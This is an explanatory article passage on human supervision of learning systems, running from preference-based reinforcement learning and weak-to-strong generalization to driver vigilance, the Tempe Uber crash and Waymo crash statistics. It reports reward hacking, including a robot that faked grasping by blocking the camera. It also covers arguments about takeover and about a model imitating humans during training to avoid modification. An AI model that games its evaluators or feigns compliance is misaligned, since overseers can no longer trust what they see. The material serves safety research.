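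The supervisors were also well rested, since each HACO experiment lasted less than an hour and participants rested for at least three hours afterwards. But people who supervised PVP complained of fatigue when the learner chose its actions at random, because the car kept jittering and could turn towards the roadside without warning. The researchers removed the randomness. Without it, the person had to drive for 6,600 steps instead of 12,300 in CARLA, and the learner succeeded in 73% of tests instead of 20%.

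Both methods assume that the person stays attentive and demonstrates good actions. The PVP paper acknowledges that poor demonstrations damage learning. An ordinary driver is also less consistent than a researcher who knows what the algorithm needs. In earlier road studies that Schwager and colleagues cite, drivers regularly intervened in a few curves but not in similar ones. Most of their interventions reflected personal preference, such as wanting to brake later, and did not correct an error. HACO would penalize the learner for these takeovers just as it does for those that prevent a crash.

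Other road users are harder to reproduce. Recorded cars keep to their paths even if the learner cuts in front of them. Simulated cars can react, but only as programmed. In self-play, the other drivers have learned the same habits as the learner. A real driver may wave the car through, misjudge a gap or look at a phone, and a learner that has never met such behaviour may handle it badly, however many kilometres it has driven.

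## Having people judge results instead of choosing actions

In the driving experiments, people either showed the learner what to do or stopped it from doing something. A person can also let the learner act alone and afterwards say which of two results is better. The learner is then limited by how well the supervisor can judge results rather than by how well the supervisor can perform the task.

### Comparing short clips

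Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained learners this way on Atari games and simulated robots. The learners never saw the game's score or any other built-in reward. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The learner acted, and reinforcement learning shifted its policy towards actions with a high predicted reward.
2. A program picked pairs of clips from the learner's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person said which clip was better, that they were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared.
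3. A second network, the reward predictor, trained on all the answers so far.

The reward predictor gives a number to each moment of a clip, although people only give it comparisons. If the numbers for the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If the predicted rewards for two clips total 3 and 2, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first clip is 73%. The Elo system turns differences in rating into chances of winning in a similar way. If the person prefers the second clip, training lowers the first total and raises the second. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never goes above 95%. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently.

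On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough for the learner to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder, and people made 5,500 comparisons for each. This took about five hours per game, roughly as long as supervisors spent blocking actions in one game in the study by Saunders and colleagues. In most games, the learner did about as well as, or slightly worse than, one trained on comparisons from a program that knew the score.

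The results varied a lot between games. In the racing game Enduro, the learner with human judges beat ordinary reinforcement learning. A learner that tries actions at random seldom passes another car, so it rarely scores, but people also preferred clips in which it got closer to passing one. In Q*bert, the learner with human judges never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human judges comes from a single run.

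The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Nobody had to demonstrate a backflip or write a formula for a good one. This is the paper's clearest case of people teaching something they could only recognise. The Atari results don't show how far a learner can surpass its judges, because the researchers compared it with other learners and not with the judges' own play.

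Judging clips doesn't make training safe, because people see each clip only after the learner has acted. ReQueST, described earlier, avoids this problem by having people rate imaginary clips before the learner acts.

### Results that only look good

One of the learners won its judges' approval without doing the task. OpenAI's blog post about this research, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

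When a real grasp and a fake one look the same from the camera's angle, people have no reason to prefer the real one. The reward predictor then gives both the same reward, and the learner is likely to settle on whichever is easier. Adding a second camera might help, but collecting more comparisons from the same camera wouldn't.

People can easily see other mistakes, as long as they keep watching. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. The reward predictor then captured only part of what mattered in Pong, and the learner sometimes avoided losing points without trying to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. People who compare clips throughout training can mark down such behaviour when it appears.

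OpenAI's post concludes that the method is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about which behaviour looks correct. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) reported that learners sometimes performed better than humans, but this depended heavily on the evaluator's judgement.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

People can also judge recordings before training begins. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, a method that starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A network learns to predict rewards with a higher total for better demonstrations, using the same formula as Christiano and colleagues. A learner then trains on the predicted rewards by reinforcement learning, without human supervision.

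Earlier methods that learn from demonstrations usually infer a reward under which the demonstrator is nearly optimal. This keeps the learner near the demonstrator's level. T-REX instead infers a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

Suppose a person ranks three recordings of a robot running 2, 4 and 6 metres, with the longest run as the best. A learner that imitates the best recording will run about 6 metres. But a reward for forward speed would explain the ranking, and under that reward a 20-metre run is even better, although no recording shows one.

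Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games with 12 demonstrations each. The demonstrators were programs at different stages of training, and their game scores determined the ranking. The table compares the best demonstration with the average scores of T-REX and of a learner that only imitated. Both learners saw the demonstrator's screen but not which buttons it pressed.

| Game | Best demonstration | Imitation only | T-REX |
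|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. But the demonstrations were poor, which left plenty of room for improvement.

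The predicted rewards were also less reliable than the scores suggest. Brown and colleagues checked them against much better play than the demonstrations contained, and found them accurate for five games but not for Pong, Q*bert or Hero. In Pong, T-REX came to favor long games without a clear winner. In Q*bert, it learned to score points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. In Hero, it scored zero. A reward that fits the ranked recordings may therefore be wrong for the better play that the learner is supposed to discover.

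Two further tests involved people. In the first, novices demonstrated five games, and game scores again determined the ranking. T-REX clearly beat the best human demonstration in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman. In the second, paid workers ranked the programs' demonstrations by watching pairs of videos. They agreed with the true scores on only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Neither test combined human demonstrations with human rankings, which a task without a score would require.

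T-REX can outperform a demonstrator even when some of the rankings are wrong, because it learns from many rankings. In a simulated hopping task, it performed well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues created these errors by randomly swapping neighbouring demonstrations. If a judge is instead always fooled in the same way, more rankings from that judge would not correct the errors.

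### When the supervisor knows less than the learner

If a learner gets much better at a task than its supervisor, even the supervisor's judgements may often be wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by having a small language model supervise a large one. The small model stands in for a person, and the large one for a future system that knows more than people do.

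The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task. Then have it answer new questions, some of them wrongly.
2. Train a large model on the small model's answers.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do.

The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

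where the three terms are the scores of the large model from step 2, the small model from step 1 and the large model from step 3. For example, suppose the small model solves 40% of a set of chess puzzles, and the large one solves 70% if it trains on correct answers. If it solves 52% after training on the small model's answers, its PGR is 12/30, or 0.4. It has passed its supervisor by 12 percentage points but is still 18 points below what it could do.

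Large models have already learned a great deal from the text they trained on before the experiment. Burns and colleagues suggest that the supervisor therefore only needs to indicate which task to do, rather than teach it. The ChessFormers outperformed the players they copied in a different way, by leaving out those players' scattered mistakes.

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, including questions about ethics and common sense, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5.

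In the chess puzzles, the model had to give the best first move. PGR could be above 0.4 if the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student got larger. Burns and colleagues got better results with a chain of models, each supervising the next larger one. With two intermediate models, the largest students improved the most. In early experiments, the method helped only a little on the language tasks.

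Results were weakest when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, the task most like the one in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and the chain of models didn't help. A large model trained to predict a weak judge's preferences may therefore remain little better than the judge.

The argument for a ceiling applies here too. With unlimited data, a student that fits its supervisor's answers would also reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes, and its PGR would be zero. It does better only because it copies imperfectly. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that peak requires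 the correct answers.

Burns and colleagues had more success when they added a term to the student's training objective that rewards it for being confident in its own answers, even if they contradict the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The term helped less, or even did harm, when the two models were similar in size.

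Supervision by a model also differs from supervision by a person in two ways that may make these results too optimistic. First, future systems will have learned a lot about how people behave, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than a large model copies a small model's mistakes. Second, the large models had already been trained on text by people who could do these tasks well, and no such text exists for tasks that no person can do.

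*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports two of these findings mathematically. It traces the main limits on the student to the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and it warns against training too long on the supervisor's answers. For tasks whose answer is a quantity, it also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student can beat its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the disagreement, measured the same way, is 3, the student's error is at most 7.

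### The argument that imitation is safer

When supervisors judge results instead of choosing actions, a learner can outperform them, but it is also rewarded for results that merely look good to them. A learner that only imitates has no such incentive, so some researchers see the limit that imitation places on performance as a safeguard.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies this argument to the worst case, in which an advanced AI system gains total control over humanity and then causes or allows its extinction. No person has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they had it, so a system that did both would be imitating people very badly. Since an advanced imitator should be good at imitating, the paper concludes that it would very likely do neither.

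Their paper answers six objections, most of which involve part of the imitator pursuing its own goal. The blog post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a system that imitates human decisions well will probably reproduce the process behind them, which includes planning. Cohen and Hutter discuss a related argument, which they attribute to Krueger, that the imitator might learn "achieve X" because it is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", and then pursue X by any means, including taking control.

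They reply that the training data rules this out. People who spend hours on the wording of one paragraph are trying very hard, but they don't first take over the world to make sure the paragraph turns out well. A system clever enough to take control should also be clever enough to notice this difference.

Hubinger and colleagues also object that a goal-seeking part of the network might imitate people during training only to avoid being changed, and then pursue its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt this. First, training an imitator doesn't require such a part to model a world that continues after the network's next adjustment. Second, the part's only useful job during training would be to pass on the output of the part that predicts human behaviour. A fixed connection could do that just as well, so training should tend to replace the goal-seeking part with one,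 though they admit this second argument isn't conclusive.

A third objection is that an imitator of human writing might continue a story about an AI that takes over the world, and act it out. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can describe a takeover in a story but can't write a plan that would work in reality, so an accurate imitation of the author can't write one either.

These arguments apply to systems that imitate very well, and no experiment has tested them. In practice, imitators are often much worse, like the one in Hester and colleagues' Atari experiments. The arguments also have little bearing on ordinary accidents, since a system trained to imitate a careful driver can copy the driver badly, drift off the road and crash.

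### A bound on what an imitator might do

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator with a mathematical guarantee. It learns in a world that never restarts, from a supervisor who may act partly at random. The learner begins with a list of possible models of the supervisor and gives each a probability. At every step, it does the following:

1. Update the probabilities from the actions the supervisor has chosen so far.
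2. Keep the most probable models. A setting α determines how many, and a smaller α keeps more.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. Take the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, let the supervisor choose.

Suppose the learner is considering two models of the driver from the earlier example. One predicts that the driver takes the short cut on 30% of days and the main road on 70%. The other predicts the short cut on 50% of days, the main road on 49% and the closed bridge on 1%. The learner then takes the short cut with probability 30%, the main road with probability 49% and the bridge with probability 0%. It asks the driver in the remaining 21% of cases. The pessimistic learner described earlier is cautious in a similar way, but about models of the world instead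 of models of the supervisor.

As long as the true model is among those it keeps, the learner can't choose any action by itself more often than the supervisor would. Asking adds a little to the total, because the supervisor may then choose that action too. If the learner asks with probability q, each action is at most 1 + q times as likely as under the supervisor alone, so an action the supervisor would never take remains impossible. If q is 1% in each of 100 decisions, an event can become at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely.

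Cohen and colleagues prove that q goes to zero over time, and that an event that is unlikely enough under the supervisor is also unlikely under the imitator. But the limits they prove are very weak. With three possible actions, a true model that starts with a probability of 1%, and α = 0.0001, the limit on queries would let a learner making ten decisions a second ask at every step for about 23 million years. For a drive of 1,000 steps, the limit on an event's probability gives no information unless the driver's own chance of causing the event is smaller than 0.00…01, with eight million zeros between the decimal point and the 1.

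With these settings, the learner also has up to a 1% chance of dropping the true model at some point, after which the protection fails. This is far too high for a danger that must stay below one in a million. A smaller α reduces the risk but weakens the limit on queries.

In a small simulation, the learner did much better than the theory guarantees. It played a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, any of whom would leave for good if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client left, and the learner asked for help about 487 times per run. That is about 4% of the real decisions, since most steps involved no request from a client. The learner's list of half a million models included the true one, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic for a real person.

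The guarantee also requires that the world respond to an action the same way no matter who chooses it. Traffic may not meet this condition if other drivers behave differently around a car with nobody at the wheel.

### The case against mimicry

Paul Christiano, who led the experiments with short clips, questions whether exact imitation is possible or even desirable. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, he accepts that a "copycat" would be safe in a simple and robust way if it never did anything its user wouldn't do. But he argues that people and machines have different abilities, so a real system can only approximate its user, and a close approximation may be useless.

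In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does.

If the robot stacks the blocks slowly, it never matches what the person does, but if it knocks them over every time, it matches the person in 5% of trials. By this measure and several other common ones, the best imitation is to fail every time. The person wants a slow, successful stack but never demonstrates one.

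One reply is to have the person operate the robot by remote control. If the robot is slow because of its arm, the person's demonstrations will be slow too, and the robot can copy them. This doesn't help if the robot's network can't learn the movement. The guarantee from Cohen and colleagues doesn't apply in that case either, because it assumes that the learner's list includes the person's actual policy. They suggest that a good approximation might also keep bad events unlikely, but they haven't proved it.

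Christiano also suggests that a person who isn't good at a task could use an AI system as a tool while demonstrating it. The next system would then imitate the person and the tool together, which would raise the limit on its performance. In Arbital's *How common is imitation?*, he argues that the main difficulty with scaling up imitation is that it may stop working, not that it will become dangerous. If that happened, developers would replace or supplement it and lose the safeguard.

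As a fallback, *Against mimicry* proposes having a person score how well the robot's actions achieve what was intended, and training the robot to get a high score. A slowly built stack then scores well and a collapsed pile scores badly. However, this also rewards the robot for making the pile look stable from where the person is standing, even if it isn't.

A compromise is to train on people's judgements but subtract points when the learner departs from what the supervisor would do. Vinyals and colleagues used such a penalty in AlphaStar, though with wins instead of human judgements. Suppose, in the roads example, that the learner loses 8 points for taking any road the driver never takes. If somebody mistakenly rates the closed bridge at 12, its score drops to 4, and the learner prefers the short cut, which scores 10. The unexplored fourth road, worth 50, still scores highest, at 42. But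 if somebody rates the bridge at 60, the penalty is too small to stop the learner from driving into the river.

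## Human supervisors on real roads

Every kind of supervision described so far needs a supervisor who notices danger in time. In the experiments, the supervisor was usually a program or a person who worked for a few hours. On a real road, a supervisor may have to watch for a whole shift in which nothing goes wrong.

Engineers sort automated cars by how much supervision they need. A *Level 2* car steers and controls its speed while a driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In a *Level 3* car, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A *Level 4* car does all the driving by itself under certain conditions. Most studies of human supervisors use Level 2 or Level 3 cars that are not learning, but the person's job is the same as in the takeover experiments.

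### How well people keep watch

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested how long people can reliably watch an automated car. In a simulator, 22 young adults watched the car drive itself for 40 minutes and had to press a button when they saw a vehicle stopped dangerously at a junction, a hazard the car could not detect. They detected 30% fewer of these hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, and reacted more slowly as time went on. They described the task as difficult and stressful.

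A follow-up with 60 licensed drivers had similar results. According to Rice University (2019), accuracy fell by between 7% and 21% over the 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes, accuracy was about 88% at best, so fresh supervisors who knew exactly what to look for still missed about one hazard in eight. The guarantees for learners that ask for help assume a supervisor who almost never makes a mistake.

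Long drives are tiring in any car, so automation might not explain all of the decline. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) compared manual and automated driving in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. According to Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, the study found that people did about equally well overall but got worse faster when the car drove. They raised more false alarms and became less able to tell dangerous vehicles from harmless ones.

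Lee and colleagues had 48 drivers brake or steer, because avoiding a collision is harder than pressing a button. Each person made four simulated drives through a town, each lasting about nine minutes. They drove two by hand and did the other two with the automation on and their hands off the wheel. About once a minute, a pedestrian or an oncoming car did something dangerous or potentially dangerous.

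The drivers looked at the real hazards equally early in both conditions but acted later when the car was driving. The times below count from the moment when the situation became dangerous, so a negative number means that the driver reacted beforehand:

| Hazard | Driving by hand | Supervising the automation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | −0.58 s | 0.39 s | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s | 0.66 s | 0.64 s |
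| Oncoming car turning across | −1.64 s | −0.59 s | 1.05 s |

At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 13 metres in a second. A camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road would not have detected this delay, because the drivers were looking. They also knew that the automation could not respond to hazards, so they had no reason to wait to see whether it would brake. Drivers might wait longer in a car that usually does brake.

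### Why a better system is harder to supervise

A supervisor has less to do as the system improves. Suppose a car needs help once every 200 miles. At 40 miles per hour, the driver watches for five hours between failures. If engineers make the car 100 times more reliable, the driver watches for 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, and then has a second or two to react.

People also adjust their monitoring to how a system has behaved. In an early experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, they missed far more failures if the system's reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied, an effect the researchers call *complacency*. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well, regardless of the system's reliability. In contrast, Greenlee and colleagues' participants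 got worse over 40 minutes even though they had nothing else to do.

Those participants also saw many hazards during the drive, while a real supervisor may see only one in several months. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) came closer to this by including only one failure in a 30-minute session. In two of the three versions of the task, more people caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten. In the third version, the timing made no difference.

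The number of failures that cause harm depends on how often the car fails and what share of those failures the supervisor misses. Suppose a car fails 100 times over some distance and its supervisor misses 12% of the failures, so 12 get through. A new version fails only 50 times over the same distance, but the supervisor has come to trust it and misses 30%, so 15 get through, more than before even though the car fails half as often. If the new version failed only 10 times, a supervisor who missed 60% would let 6 through, so a large enough improvement in the car outweighs the loss of attention. The risk is greatest when the car is good enough that people stop watching but still needs supervision.

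### How long a takeover takes

A supervisor who notices the danger, or gets a warning, still needs time to take control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 experimental conditions, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a critical event on the road. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 85 metres in that time.

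The averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Several things made a difference:

- Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds.
- Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were a full second faster the next time.
- In urgent situations the average was 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 when there was little urgency.

The second result suggests that these studies may overestimate how well supervisors handle rare failures, since a real supervisor may be taking over for the first time in months. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

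The average takeover time also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers need. If nine drivers take 2 seconds and a tenth takes 10, the average is 2.8 seconds, but a car that gives 3 seconds' warning leaves the tenth driver too little time. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically follow this lopsided pattern and can differ substantially between real cars and simulators. Much earlier warnings would not fully solve the problem, because drivers may take them for false alarms and ignore them. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car should predict how long its current driver will need and add a margin.

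Some cars on sale give far less warning than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports real-vehicle tests in which one car alerted the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another did so 0.47 seconds before. A driver who relied on either warning would almost certainly take over too late.

The danger continues after the driver takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars on real roads. They measured *time-to-collision*, the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time-to-collision of 6 seconds.

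In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time-to-collision reached a lower point in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. A car takes time to slow down even under a good driver, so these figures don't mean that the drivers made things worse. Because of that delay, a supervisor who waits until the last safe moment for the machine takes over too late.

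Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers by hand. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and in 97 of those, the vehicle visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late or didn't match them. If the car's software had the same gap, it had no basis for warning the driver.

All these data come from drivers who did take over. They can't show how often a driver should have done so and didn't notice.

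### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, had an experimental self-driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

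The pedestrian, a 49-year-old woman, was walking a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB notes that the road was dry and had street lighting. The last seconds went like this, according to Bus & Motorcoach News, Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*, which all draw on the investigation:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detects the pedestrian but does not classify her as one. |
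| 5.6 to 1.5 | It changes its classification several times. Each change resets the tracking, so the car does not recognise that she is moving into its path. |
| 1.5 | She is partly in the car's lane. The car plans to swerve around her as if she were standing still. |
| Just under 1.5 | It classifies her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and drops the plan. |
| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency. It is travelling at 40 miles per hour. |
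| 0.2 | It warns the operator, who grabs the wheel. |

The car was travelling at 40 miles per hour and was about 100 metres away when it first detected her. It would have covered 49 metres during an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds and another 23 metres under hard braking, so a warning at first detection would have left enough room to stop. The actual warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from her.

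The operator was looking down towards her phone instead of at the road, and Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on it. She had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes.

She was also the only protection left. Uber's developers had disabled their system's emergency braking and steering because these behaved erratically, so the car could only slow down gradually. The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, although other companies used two. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

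The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of the tests.

The car did not alert its operator when it needed help, like the CoinRun learner that requested help only after it had passed the coin. The operator was not watching the road, a lapse to be expected of many people given the vigilance studies, though few would go as far as watching a video. Either failure alone might have been harmless. Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised the pedestrian and started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. That fixes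 the failure in the car, but safety in the next unfamiliar situation would again depend on the operator.

### How companies use people now

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, gave up on partly automated driving years before the Tempe crash. Waymo says it found that people testing such a system stopped paying attention once they trusted the car, so it decided to build cars that need no driver.

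Companies still test their cars with a *test driver* at the controls, who can take over at any time. Some also keep an employee in the car for the first months of a passenger service. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin started this way in 2025, and Electrek put its total distance without supervision at 380,000 miles in July 2026. Human drivers have about four police-reportable crashes per million miles in the cities where robotaxis operate, so they would have about 1.5 over that distance. A service as dangerous as the average driver would have a 21% chance of no crashes, so a clean record over 380,000 miles would be weak evidence that removing the employee was safe.

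Driverless services also employ *remote staff*, who may be several miles or several thousand miles away. They see the car's camera images and answer its queries, such as whether to go round a lorry blocking the lane. This avoids the problem of vigilance, because nobody has to watch a car that is driving normally. But a person who needs several seconds to look at the images and reply can't prevent a collision one second away, so the car has to be able to stop or wait safely without an answer. It also has to detect when it needs help, which the Uber car failed to do.

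The public has little information about how much work human supervisors do. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that companies don't have to report how many miles they drive or whether a person was supervising. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but the other companies do not. A crash database also can't show how often a car requested help from remote staff and then drove on safely.

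IIHS counted 89 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough for a person to report to the police. Of these, 64 happened without a supervisor and 25 with one. These counts don't show whether the cars crashed less often with a person in the driver's seat, because IIHS had only the driverless mileage.

California has also collected counts of *disengagements*, in which the automation switches off and the test driver takes control. People have often used these counts to rank companies, but they depend on much more than how well the software drives:

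- **Where the car drives.** A car on a quiet suburban road needs less help than one in a city centre.
- **What the company tells its drivers.** A company that wants its drivers to take over at the first doubt will have more disengagements than one that lets the car try.
- **How attentive the driver is.** Somebody who watches a video for the whole trip records no disengagements unless the car itself gives up.
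- **What counts.** A driver may take over to avoid a crash or just to turn into a petrol station.

Wang and Zhou's data show how much the last of these matters, at least in privately owned cars. Of their 16,446 takeovers, they kept only 6,206, or 38%, as cases in which the driver continued following the lane or the car ahead. They excluded unclear cases and takeovers in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, all of which a raw count would have included without distinction.

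Ranking companies by disengagements also rewards the wrong behaviour, because the easiest way to improve the figure is to have test drivers wait longer before they step in.

### Whether the cars have passed human level

Crash rates are better evidence than disengagements. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody in the driver's seat. For each of 11 types of crash, it compares the cars' crash rate with a human rate calculated from police-reported crashes and the total miles people drove. Waymo's cars had 79% fewer crashes with injuries (Claims Journal, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026). *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (Harvey, 2025) gives reductions of 85% for suspected serious injuries and 96% for crashes at intersections.

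This was Waymo's own analysis. IIHS did an independent one in 2026, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles and people had 4.06, a difference of 68%. For crashes with injuries, the difference was 81%. It varied a lot between cities:

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
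|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher (small sample) |

The hardest part was making crashes of human-driven and automated vehicles comparable. People report only about half of all crashes to the police, while companies have had to report even a scraped undercarriage. IIHS therefore judged whether an ordinary person would have reported each automated-vehicle crash. Of the 736 crashes from all companies, it counted only 22%.

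Somebody else might judge differently, but Waymo would need 203 reportable crashes over 50 million miles, instead of 64, to match the human rate. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, because the statistical uncertainty with 64 crashes puts the true difference between about 60% and 76%.

A more serious limit is that the cars and human drivers may make different trips. A Level 4 service chooses its operating conditions, so it can avoid certain roads or stop in bad weather, while people drive everywhere. Comparing the same cities and years removes only part of this difference. The cars also had remote staff, so the crash rate measures the cars and staff together.

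Waymo's cars have now driven much further. Hawkins, in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports Waymo's claim that they have 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and adds that some safety advocates call the data incomplete.

### Why deaths take so long to compare

Fatal crashes are too rare for a similar comparison. A well-known calculation from RAND, a US research institute, shows how far a fleet would have to drive. American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same rate r, the probability that it drives m miles without a death is

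e^(−rm).

Showing with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers requires this probability to be at most 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, rm must be about 3, so m is 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to show the same thing. To show that its rate is at most half the human one, it would have to drive 550 million miles without a death.

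The 170 million miles in Waymo's claim are therefore too few, even if no one died during them. A fleet as deadly as the average driver would have about a 16% chance of covering that distance without a death. The calculation also assumes that the fleet's driving stays the same, but companies keep updating their software, and some of the miles come from versions no longer in use. Crashes with injuries are more common, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles, but a car that avoids ordinary collisions very well could still have a rare fault that kills people.

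### What the record says about a ceiling

Comparisons of Waymo's cars with human drivers use the average driver's crash rate, which includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. IIHS's president gives this as a reason for Waymo's lower rate, since human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". The lower rate therefore does not by itself show that a learner has passed its supervisor on a real road.

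Waymo also built a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. In simulations of imminent crashes, this simulated driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 68% difference in real crashes, because the simulations started from situations that were already dangerous. Still, it suggests that constant attention alone could account for much of a self-driving car's advantage over the average driver.

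A company is also unlikely to use average drivers as its supervisors. If it trains a car on sober, professional test drivers who crash half as often as the public, a car that imitates them perfectly would also crash half as often. It would beat the public's crash rate without being better than its supervisors. To find out whether the car was safer than they were, one would need those drivers' crash rate on the same roads.

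Even that would not settle whether imitation imposes a ceiling, since these cars don't learn by imitation alone. Developers also use simulation, hand-written rules and rewards, as in the Waymo experiment described earlier. The cars' sensors also cover every direction at once, which no driver's eyes can do. A low crash rate is therefore possible whether or not pure imitation has a strict ceiling.

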